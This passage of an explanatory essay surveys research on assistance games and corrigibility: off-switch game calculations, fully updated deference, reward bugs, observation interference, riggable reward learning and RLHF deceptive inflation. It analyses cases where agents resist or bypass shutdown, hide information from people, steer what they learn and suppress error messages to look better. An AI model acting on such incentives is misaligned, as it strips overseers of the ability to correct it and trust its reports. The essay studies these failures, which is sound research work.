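A reward-maximising robot that stopped learning while it held this belief scores the plan at its mean reward, 7, and keeps that score whatever the person does. Even if it correctly predicts that she will press the switch one time in ten, it expects to lose 7 each time she does, so it values deferring at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and bypasses the switch. The person's true expected reward is then 7, instead of the 9 she would get if the robot deferred.

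Both robots expect her to press the switch equally often, but the assistive robot expects her to press it when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that misses this connection between the switch and the plan to one that lightning might switch off. If the chance of shutdown doesn't depend on U, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options.

The press of the switch is also new evidence, so the earlier result about maximising mean reward does not apply here.

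A robot that maximises a fixed reward does not always resist shutdown. In the first case, the plan's mean reward is −2, so the robot switches itself off. This is safe, but the robot never finds out whether the plan would have helped, which it would have done six times in ten.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad. In the second case, deferring is then worth

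0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε = 9 − 11ε

This is better than acting, which is worth 7, only while ε is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the assistive robot bypasses the switch too. The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she makes no mistakes | Mistake rate above which the robot stops deferring |
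|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the first row, the robot switches itself off when it stops deferring. In the other two, it acts without permission.

Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results also hold only if human feedback does not reduce the reward, as Garber and colleagues note. In the 90 per cent case, an interruption that reduced the reward by more than 2 would end deference, even to a person who never makes mistakes.

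Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a person who is noisily rational, and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decisions depend on U, measured by the slope π′. The second term is what corrections, meaning decisions that override the robot's best guess, would lose on average if they were random. The robot defers when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the bell curve and the type of mistakes the human makes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

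Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would make poor decisions about when to switch it off.

A designer could try to make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced its value to people. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Value was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted.

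### Following orders or inferring preferences

A shutdown command is one kind of order, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether a robot should follow orders in general. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. One robot always obeys, while another infers what the person wants from all her orders so far and then does what seems best for her.

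If someone always wants coffee but asks for tea by mistake one morning in ten, an obedient robot brings the right drink 90 per cent of the time. Another robot infers the person's preference from their orders. If it starts from even odds and hears three orders for coffee and one for tea, it puts the odds that they prefer coffee at 81 to 1, so it ignores the order for tea and brings coffee. As it hears more orders, it will almost always bring the right drink.

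Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best robot that infers a person's preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, in which case its best policy is to obey. Over time it learns to follow only the orders that are best for her. People who make more mistakes eventually have more to gain from this robot, but it learns more slowly from their orders.

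This result depends on the robot considering everything that matters to her. Suppose she has a sore throat one morning in five and really wants tea on those mornings, but the robot's model leaves out sore throats. The robot treats her tea orders as mistakes and keeps bringing coffee, so it is right 80 per cent of the time, while the obedient robot is still right 90 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and a reward that depended on ten features. A robot whose model left out some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the obedient one. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

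A robot can refuse an order no matter how often the order is repeated if its model of the person's preferences is missing a relevant feature. Suppose three routes differ in length and toll, and the middle route is exactly halfway between the other two on both. No weighting of length and toll makes the middle route better than both of the others. If the person orders the middle route because the other two are icy, a robot whose model omits ice will never find a reward function that explains her choice.

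#### Checking for missing features

The simulated robots acted on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, ignoring the prior, rather than on the full Bayesian belief. This method has two advantages here. The robot follows her first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. It also takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how rational she is, because that error rescales the estimated rewards without changing which action ranks highest. The optimal Bayesian robot has neither advantage, since a strong prior can outweigh her orders.

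Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, then calculates the share of those orders it would have followed if each had been the only one it had heard. If the share is well below 100 per cent, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a check based on ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

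### Deference that fades as the agent learns

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources could disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI considers three goals equally likely and starts working on the first. When its programmers move to shut it down, it concludes that one of the other two must be right. Under the argument for assistance, the AI should now accept shutdown, because the programmers know which goal is correct and will pursue it themselves.

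Suppose the AI can achieve 10 for a goal if it works on that goal alone, 5 for each goal if it splits its effort, and nothing for a goal it ignores. The programmers can achieve 6 for the correct goal without the AI. Guessing and splitting each have an expected value of 5, so shutdown, which is worth 6, is the best of these options. But the AI could also resist shutdown, study the programmers until it knows which goal they have, and then achieve nearly 10.

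The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Return to the plan with a 60 per cent chance of being good, and suppose the person makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. If she presses the switch, the chance that the plan is good falls to about 7 per cent. Complying is worth 0. But suppose the robot could block the switch and watch her until it could tell a good plan from a bad one 99 per cent of the time. Acting only on a favourable verdict would be worth

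0.073 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.927 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.54

So the robot resists, even though it has treated the press as strong evidence against the plan. If she made mistakes only 1 per cent of the time, the result would be slightly below zero and the robot would comply. It resists when it expects its own investigation to be sufficiently more reliable than her decision.

If the robot's model is correct, this resistance benefits the person on average, and a robot that has learned what she wants needs an off switch less. The objection is most serious when the model is wrong. Arbital argues that nobody knows how to specify a prior that would lead an advanced AI to people's real values after it had seen all the evidence. The AI would instead settle on some other goal and defend it as any agent with a fixed reward would. If it could foresee this, it would start resisting before it had finished learning.

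Making the AI believe that it can no longer learn does not help to make it accept shutdown. It accepts shutdown only because it thinks that people's actions depend on the correct goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them.

#### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate about this objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which did much of the work on assistance games.

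The post illustrates the problem using an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but it could ask and then carry on, because no answer would make it question whether to make paperclips.

Russell replied that the AI would still allow shutdown for the reasons given in the original paper, since it begins with a weak prior and only gradually becomes more certain. He also rejected the complaint that the design merely replaces the problem of specifying values with that of specifying how to learn them. He pointed out that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

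Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI will learn what it needs from people and then pursue those values without human involvement. Nobody would need to shut down an AI with a perfect rule, so in his view the approach provides no protection against an imperfect rule.

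Russell and Yudkowsky are partly describing different stages of the AI's learning. Russell's reply is strongest while the AI is still very uncertain and people are its best source of information, while Yudkowsky's position is strongest once the AI can learn almost everything it needs without their cooperation. The off-switch calculation suggests that the AI can begin to resist before it has finished learning, but only if it expects to become a better judge than the person at the switch.

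### Errors in the reward function

An error in the code can mean that the agent never has an incentive to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, so it is slightly better when θ is 0 but gives −50 when θ is 1.

In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ. Neither value of θ would make the safe action look better to it, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average, however well the person gives orders.

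Carey then adds a shutdown command, which the robot can receive after it has started the risky action. The faulty robot ignores the command because it still expects a positive reward from continuing. The earlier guarantees do not apply, since they assume that the robot's belief is correct.

Carey tries several remedies:

- **Forced shutdown.** The robot must obey the shutdown command. The person orders the safe action, then shuts down any robot that does something else. The average reward is now 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where it could be shut down, it takes it.
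- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now accepts shutdown, but so does the working one, and nothing gets done.
- **Compensation.** The robot receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly. If avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch, the robot avoids it.

One reply is that the robot should have considered the possibility of a sign error. Suppose the person picks an order at random 1 per cent of the time. Under Carey's payoffs, a robot that gave the minus sign a prior probability of only about 0.4 per cent would then obey a shutdown command. A small amount of doubt can therefore restore deference, provided the robot doubts the assumption that is actually wrong.

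Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning exactly over every possible world and reward is far beyond any computer, so designers would need approximations, which would also have to be free of serious bugs. Checks on the model can also fail. For example, the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues propose would not catch a robot that confuses two actions. If a person always chooses the better action and the robot records both as the same one, its predictions look perfect, but it could choose the worse one every time when it starts to act for itself.

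Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system was faulty. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related criticism of the off-switch result, that it assumes an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility. The paper instead modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, and claims this can be done with any goal. If so, a reward-maximising agent could be corrigible too, and the difference between assistive and reward-maximising designs would matter less for shutdown.

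### Agents that do not value learning

Even an agent with no bugs may not defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the assumptions about rational choice behind the result. The robot must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without these assumptions, information can have a negative value.

Some decision theories, for example, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer not to learn. Designers could avoid these theories, but Neth points out that many people are cautious about risk and ambiguity, and may want an AI that shares their caution.

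Certainty that the agent will update correctly is also hard to justify. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems have to approximate it. An advanced agent would probably realise that its updating could go wrong. If it gives this any probability, then in some situations it will maximise expected utility by refusing free information.

#### Deferring and listening

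Neth's other objection is that a small chance of a misleading answer can stop an agent from deferring, even if it always values learning. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves the booking with probability 0.9, and approved bookings are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

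The assistant would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but deferring also commits it to doing what she says, which can reduce the expected reward. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no. The assistant then estimates a chance of about 16 per cent that she would like the hotel. A booking she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes −5, so the expected value of booking is still about 2.8, and an assistant that was free to choose after listening would book the hotel anyway.

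Not deferring may be the right decision if the assistant's prior is accurate. Neth accepts this but argues that it defeats the purpose of the off switch, which was supposed to protect people when designers could not specify a reward function correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

Neth also considers the reply that such failures might be rare. He answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that nobody has shown failures would be rare, since people often misreport their preferences, even to themselves. His objection is to the guarantee that an assistive agent will defer, and such an agent may still defer in most situations. Neth says his argument is compatible with the broader idea of having AI systems learn people's preferences over time, but that this idea needs firmer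 foundations.

### When the person and the agent know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues remove this condition but still assume she is perfectly rational. In their *partially observable* off-switch game, the person and the agent each see part of the situation before the agent decides whether to act, defer or switch itself off.

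In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
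|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the person doesn't know which code she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0, where approval is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

They can do better if the agent runs the old code without asking and defers only when it has the new code. The old code then earns 3 or loses 1, and she still stops the new code from crashing version 1.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The agent sometimes bypasses the switch even though both are rational and want the same thing. On version 2.0, it runs old code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was.

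If the agent in this example could tell the person which code it has, she could approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an expected payoff of 2, and the agent could always defer. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer in optimal play if it can tell the person everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. If instead the person can tell the agent everything she has observed, or her observations add nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to defer.

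Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability. One type of code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and the other works on 1.1 and 2.0:

| Her system | First type of code | Second type of code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by deferring to her with both types of code. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the agent should run the first type without asking and defer only with the second. She then refuses the second type only on version 1.0, where running it would lose 5, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

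Giving her more information made a better joint plan possible, one in which she can infer which code the agent has from its decision to defer. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which adding one message to those the agent can send changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. In other games, restricting what the person can say has the same effect.

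Adding information or communication never lowers the expected payoff when the person and the agent both respond to it optimally. But if the person ignores what the agent's decision to defer reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give the agent a reason to interfere with what she sees.

A designer who wants people to keep control may therefore have to accept a lower payoff or reward deference separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the second approach, adapting the game of Garber and colleagues. It shows that adding a small set of utilities can guarantee corrigibility in that game, so the agent's willingness to be shut down no longer depends only on what it expects to learn from the human.

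## What happens when the agent's model of people is wrong

The case for the assistive agent depends on the agent understanding the person. It assumes that she knows what she wants and that her preferences don't change. It also assumes that her true reward is among the candidates the agent considers, and that she acts as the agent's human model predicts. An agent seldom notices when one of these assumptions is false, and it can grow steadily more certain of something untrue.

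### Confident mistakes

Suppose a robot is learning whether a person prefers sandwiches or soup for lunch. Each day it sees whether she picks up bread or tomatoes first. It starts from even odds and assumes that she picks the ingredient for her preferred meal nine days in ten. Each day she picks bread therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers sandwiches by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each day she picks tomatoes divides them by 9.

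In fact she prefers soup, but the bread is closer, so she picks it up first six days in ten. After six days of bread and four of tomatoes, the robot's odds are

9⁶ / 9⁴ = 81 to 1

and it is 99 per cent sure that she prefers sandwiches. A robot that knew how often soup lovers reach for the bread would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for each day of bread and by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for each day of tomatoes. Its odds on sandwiches would be 1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴, or about 0.04, so it would be 96 per cent sure that she prefers soup. Both robots saw the same ten days.

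More evidence makes the first robot worse. After 100 days in the same proportions, its odds on sandwiches pass 10¹⁹ to 1.

This confidence also stops the robot from asking. In the two-step job, a perfect answer was worth 16(1 − p) to the agent. At odds of 81 to 1 that is only 0.2, so the robot would not ask a question that reduced the reward by 1, although the answer would really be worth 16. (Overconfidence ends deference to an off switch in the same way.)

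A reward-maximising agent that stopped learning after ten days would hold the same false belief, because it applies the same rule to the same evidence. The assistive agent still sees what happens next, such as a sandwich left on the plate. But it interprets the leftovers with whatever model of people it has, and one uneaten sandwich barely changes odds of 10¹⁹ to 1.

The robot makes a similar error when its list of possible goals leaves out what the person wants. In the first kitchen example, it treated tomatoes as proof that she wanted soup, because the only alternative was a sandwich that needed none. If she wants a tomato salad, the robot will still be certain that she wants soup. It gave salad a probability of zero at the start, and Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so no evidence can raise it.

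Designers can add a candidate called "something else", which treats her four possible moves as equally likely. If its probability starts at 10 per cent, with the rest split evenly between the two recipes, it rises to 14 per cent when she takes tomatoes. The remaining doubt gives the robot a reason to wait or ask, but no information about what to cook.

Preferences can also change. The standard game keeps θ fixed until the end, so the agent gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose the robot's model is now correct, and a person who likes sandwiches picks up bread first on 18 days out of 20. She then comes to prefer soup and picks up tomatoes first at the same rate. The robot needs about 20 more days before it considers the two meals equally likely. If it had allowed a 5 per cent chance of a change each day, it would have considered soup more likely after two days of tomatoes in a row.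 However, if she still preferred sandwiches and picked up tomatoes first on a single day, the robot's confidence in sandwiches would fall from 99 per cent to about 65.

### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

A person reorganising her desk may not know which layout suits her until she has worked with it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a simple version of this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. In each round:

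1. the person says which arm she would like to pull;
2. the robot pulls that arm or a different one;
3. she sees the arm and the payout, while the robot sees only her requests and its own pulls.

The pair try to minimise *regret*, the expected payout they lose by not always pulling the best arm.

If the person already knows which arm is best and asks for it most often, the robot can pull the arm she has requested most. With two arms and a person who asks for the better one 90 per cent of the time, the robot makes at most 2.5 wrong pulls on average, by the paper's bound, however long the game lasts. In the standard bandit problem, where the player has to learn from payouts which arm is best, even the best strategy's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

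Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can still help a learner if she asks most often for the arm with the best average reward so far. The robot follows her most frequent request, but it also tries every arm occasionally, and less often over time. These trials let her reconsider arms she may have abandoned too early, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

A robot that is programmed to assume a person already knows what she likes has no reason to test new options for her. Suppose her usual desk layout is worth 0.5 a day. A new layout has a 70 per cent chance each day of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, so it averages 0.7. There is a 30 per cent chance that her first day with it is bad and she asks for the old one back. A robot that follows her most frequent request, or her latest one if there is a tie, then keeps the old layout for good, and she loses an average of 0.2 a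 day. She would have got stuck without the robot too, but a robot programmed to allow for her learning would have given the new layout a few more days.

#### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

The robot never sees the payouts, so it has to infer them from the person's requests. Suppose she uses a simple strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, requesting the same arm again after a payout and a random different one after a failure. On her own, she would never settle on the best arm. But if each pull either pays or doesn't, the robot can tell from her next request which happened. It then knows everything she knows and can follow the best known strategy for the standard problem.

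Chan and colleagues also show that her requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best for the robot's probability of choosing wrongly to be at most f. With four arms and f at 10 per cent, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

#### What the wrong model did in simulations

The researchers then trained neural networks to help several kinds of simulated person over 50 rounds with four arms. One robot for each kind had the correct model. Another assumed that the person already knew the best arm and asked for it about nine times in ten. The table gives the change in total payout compared with no help:

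| How the person chooses | Correct model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might prove good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible learner) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

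Four of the five learners would have done better with no robot than with one that assumed they already knew what they liked. All these robots are assistive by the definitions used here, but continuing to learn did not make up for a wrong model of the human. The Gittins learner's small loss under the correct model comes from imperfect training, since the robot could always have copied her requests.

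A model of people can be wrong even if it accounts for their learning. The robot trained to help the Gittins learner reduced the payout for every simulated person except the one who used the upper credible limit. The robot trained on the first kind of learner in the table helped every type except the Gittins learner, who had little room for improvement.

In a separate test, a robot only watched five choices and inferred the payout rates. When it assumed the person already knew these rates, its belief about them ended up worse than its starting guess for three of the five learners. A reward-maximising agent would inherit this error directly.

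The robot's behaviour also depended on its model of the person. In a variant where the robot could pull an arm itself or let her choose, the robot that expected her to learn first pulled arms to help her learn, then watched what she chose, and finally settled on the arm it thought best. The robot that assumed she already knew skipped the first stage.

These results involve no real people, and the slot machines never change in response to anyone's actions. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later wrote that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He still agreed with the paper's central point, that people often discover their preferences through experience and a robot should allow for this. But he saw no obvious way to build this into practical algorithms, and said the paper had avoided the problem by training a network to find the solution. He would have preferred an application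 with human data, and knew of nobody in AI safety who had really built on the work.

### When a helpful agent hides information

A person can also be mistaken about her situation, and an agent can influence what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an agent that fully shares her goals would ever hide information from her. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give her more information. They find that an agent that shares her goals can have three reasons to interfere.

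An agent may hide information from a person to pass on something that only the agent knows. Suppose a person is choosing a version of CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. She can see which versions are available, but only the agent knows which will work with her other software, and all it can do is hide entries from her list. If two of the five available versions are compatible and she chooses at random, she picks a working one 40 per cent of the time from the full list. If the agent hides the other three, she picks a working one every time.

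Someone who knows the agent's rule for hiding those entries learns more from the short list than from the long one, even though the short list seems to contain less information. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged in this way, by the agent's whole policy, at least one optimal pair of policies involves none. The agent also doesn't need to hide individual facts if it can tell her everything it knows without giving anything up, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't.

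An agent may also misrepresent a person's options to find out what she wants. For example, she chooses between two computers for a job, and the agent later chooses one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both machines on offer today have ordinary processors, but the agent can make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks.

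In the paper, her favourite brand is worth 1 today and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If the agent shows her the truth, she gets 1 today and the agent has an even chance of choosing correctly later, for an expected total of 6. If it misleads her, she picks a brand blindly, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the agent learns which type she wants, for an expected total of 10.5.

The agent could also ask. If a question reduces the reward by c, asking gives 11 − c, so the trick is better only when c is more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues are concerned with agents that face many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. They prove that this reason for using the trick disappears if the agent and the person can communicate freely. The reason also applies only to an agent that is still learning.

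The last reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two options. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

| What she reads | Chance she chooses correctly | Expected reward |
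|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% when 1 is at stake, 99.9% when 7 is | 3.862 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.928 |

The agent therefore shows her the summary, for a gain of 0.066. This choice depends on its estimate of how rational she is. With β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52, so an agent that wrongly assumed β = 1 would show her the summary, withholding information she could have used and leaving her 0.19 worse off.

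Emmons and colleagues studied a game with five products. Each has two features, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one feature of every product, the agent sees the other feature of some of them, and the agent can hide products from her. If the agent has seen that feature for two products and leaves her only the product it expects to be best, she gets an average value of about 1.21. This is more than the 1.00 she would average by picking at random from all five, but less than the 1.33 she would average by reliably choosing the one that looks best to her. In simulations, the agent hid more products when it had more private information or when the person chose more randomly.

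### When an agent gains by steering what it learns

The agent with the false graphics machine misled the person in order to learn her true preference. It would be worse if an agent influenced her answers so that it ended up with a reward that is easier to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as its reward function. A career in banking gives a reward of 10 if the answer was "banker", and a career in medicine gives a reward of 1 if the answer was "doctor".

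Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can then choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. It would ask her even at a penalty of 1, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although the penalty makes asking her worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to learn.

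They tested this on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step has a penalty of 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its reward is an equal mixture of the two careers. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to her:

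| What the parents would say | Standard agent expects | Standard agent really gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Unknown and independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but they agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent avoids both parents and collects the money, because an answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. In the second, it walks to its mother to get information it already has. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer, although only the mother's answer counts.

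Here the agent's actions cannot shift the average reward function it expects to learn, yet it learns the wrong thing whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time. In a more extreme example from the paper, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. If the agent swaps the rewards beforehand, each reward is still equally likely, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

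#### Why a correct assistive agent has no reason to steer

An assistive agent with a correct human model would do none of this as long as θ is fixed. Its actions can affect what it finds out, but they cannot change what the person wants. If it can predict that both parents will say "doctor", it already believes that medicine is right, and avoiding them won't change that. Armstrong and colleagues write the condition as

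P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible state of the world and h is everything the agent has seen and done. The world determines the reward function R, and the history only provides evidence about the world. They call such a process *uninfluenceable*, and the assistive agent's belief about θ has this form.

An agent with a wrong model of people still has no reason to steer their answers if it uses the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. This is because its possible future beliefs still average out to its current belief. But practical systems may use a different model for each task. Suppose one part of an agent has learned that a leading question gets the answer "banker" 90 per cent of the time, whatever the person wants, while another part treats every answer as 90 per cent reliable. If the agent starts from even odds and uses the career payoffs above, it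 expects 8.2 from the leading question and 5 from a neutral one. But it would become a banker whatever the person said, so its actual expected payoff is 5 either way.

The argument also fails if the agent can change θ. If its objective is to satisfy whatever the person ends up wanting, it gains by making her want something easy to provide. If its objective is to satisfy her original preferences, it no longer has this incentive, but it also has no reason to respect a genuine change of mind.

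The counterfactual approach has a similar drawback. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can't influence that reward, but people can't revise it either. They warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the assistive design, whose main attraction is that people can keep correcting it. A reward-maximising agent has the same problem if it acts while its reward model is still being trained, but not once it stops learning.

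### Why RLHF can reward misleading behaviour

In RLHF, the agent's score depends on what evaluators think it has done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of this. An evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the agent by

apparent value = Σ (probability she gives to each explanation) × (its value to her)

If developers train the agent as if she had seen everything, it learns to maximise apparent value.

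The paper's main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time and is worth 4. A visible failure is worth −2 and a hidden one −3, because hidden errors are harder to fix. If the log contains no message, the evaluator thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75 per cent chance that it never tried the installation, which is worth 0. She therefore values an empty log at −0.75, which is better than a visible error. Suppressing errors raises the apparent value from 1 to about 1.6 and lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5. The agent stops suppressing errors only if she thinks an empty log has more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure.

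Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for an agent making its work look better than it is. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where an agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. For example, it may print a long log that nobody wants to read, because the evaluator could mistake a silent success for idleness. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these faults, assuming that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees.

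Experiments have found similar behaviour in language models. Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 experiments, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches models to mislead people. Lang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important.

In an assistance game, the same kind of installation can give the agent a reason to reveal errors. In a version by Emmons and colleagues, the installation again works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best agent switches logging on.

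This comparison favours assistance partly because it sets an optimal assistive agent against an RLHF system with a wrong model of the human. An assistive agent that assumed the evaluator saw everything would make the same mistake. It would see her prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, conclude that she likes hidden failures, and give her more of them.

A better model of what the evaluator sees can help in RLHF too. When Lang and colleagues built one into the training, the agent found the truly best policy in three of four test cases where the standard method had failed, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show how much she minds the suppression. An assistive agent that learned only from the same comparisons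 would face the same ambiguity, but it might be able to ask her.

### Do people have a utility function at all?

All the remedies so far assume that some true θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (December 2025) objects that the framework represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Every candidate in Θ ranks all outcomes on a single scale, so no evidence can lead the agent to conclude that she has no such scale.

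Suppose a person chooses a sandwich over soup, soup over salad, and salad over a sandwich, each 80 per cent of the time. No set of fixed values for the three meals can produce this pattern. The Boltzmann model fits it best by giving all three the same value, so the robot concludes that she is indifferent and that her choices are random. It then has no reason to ask what she would like, although her choices are quite predictable.

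Some preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in banking, and may still be unable to rank them if either offered a slightly higher salary. A utility function would have to give the two careers equal value, but then any rise in salary would make one preferable to the other.

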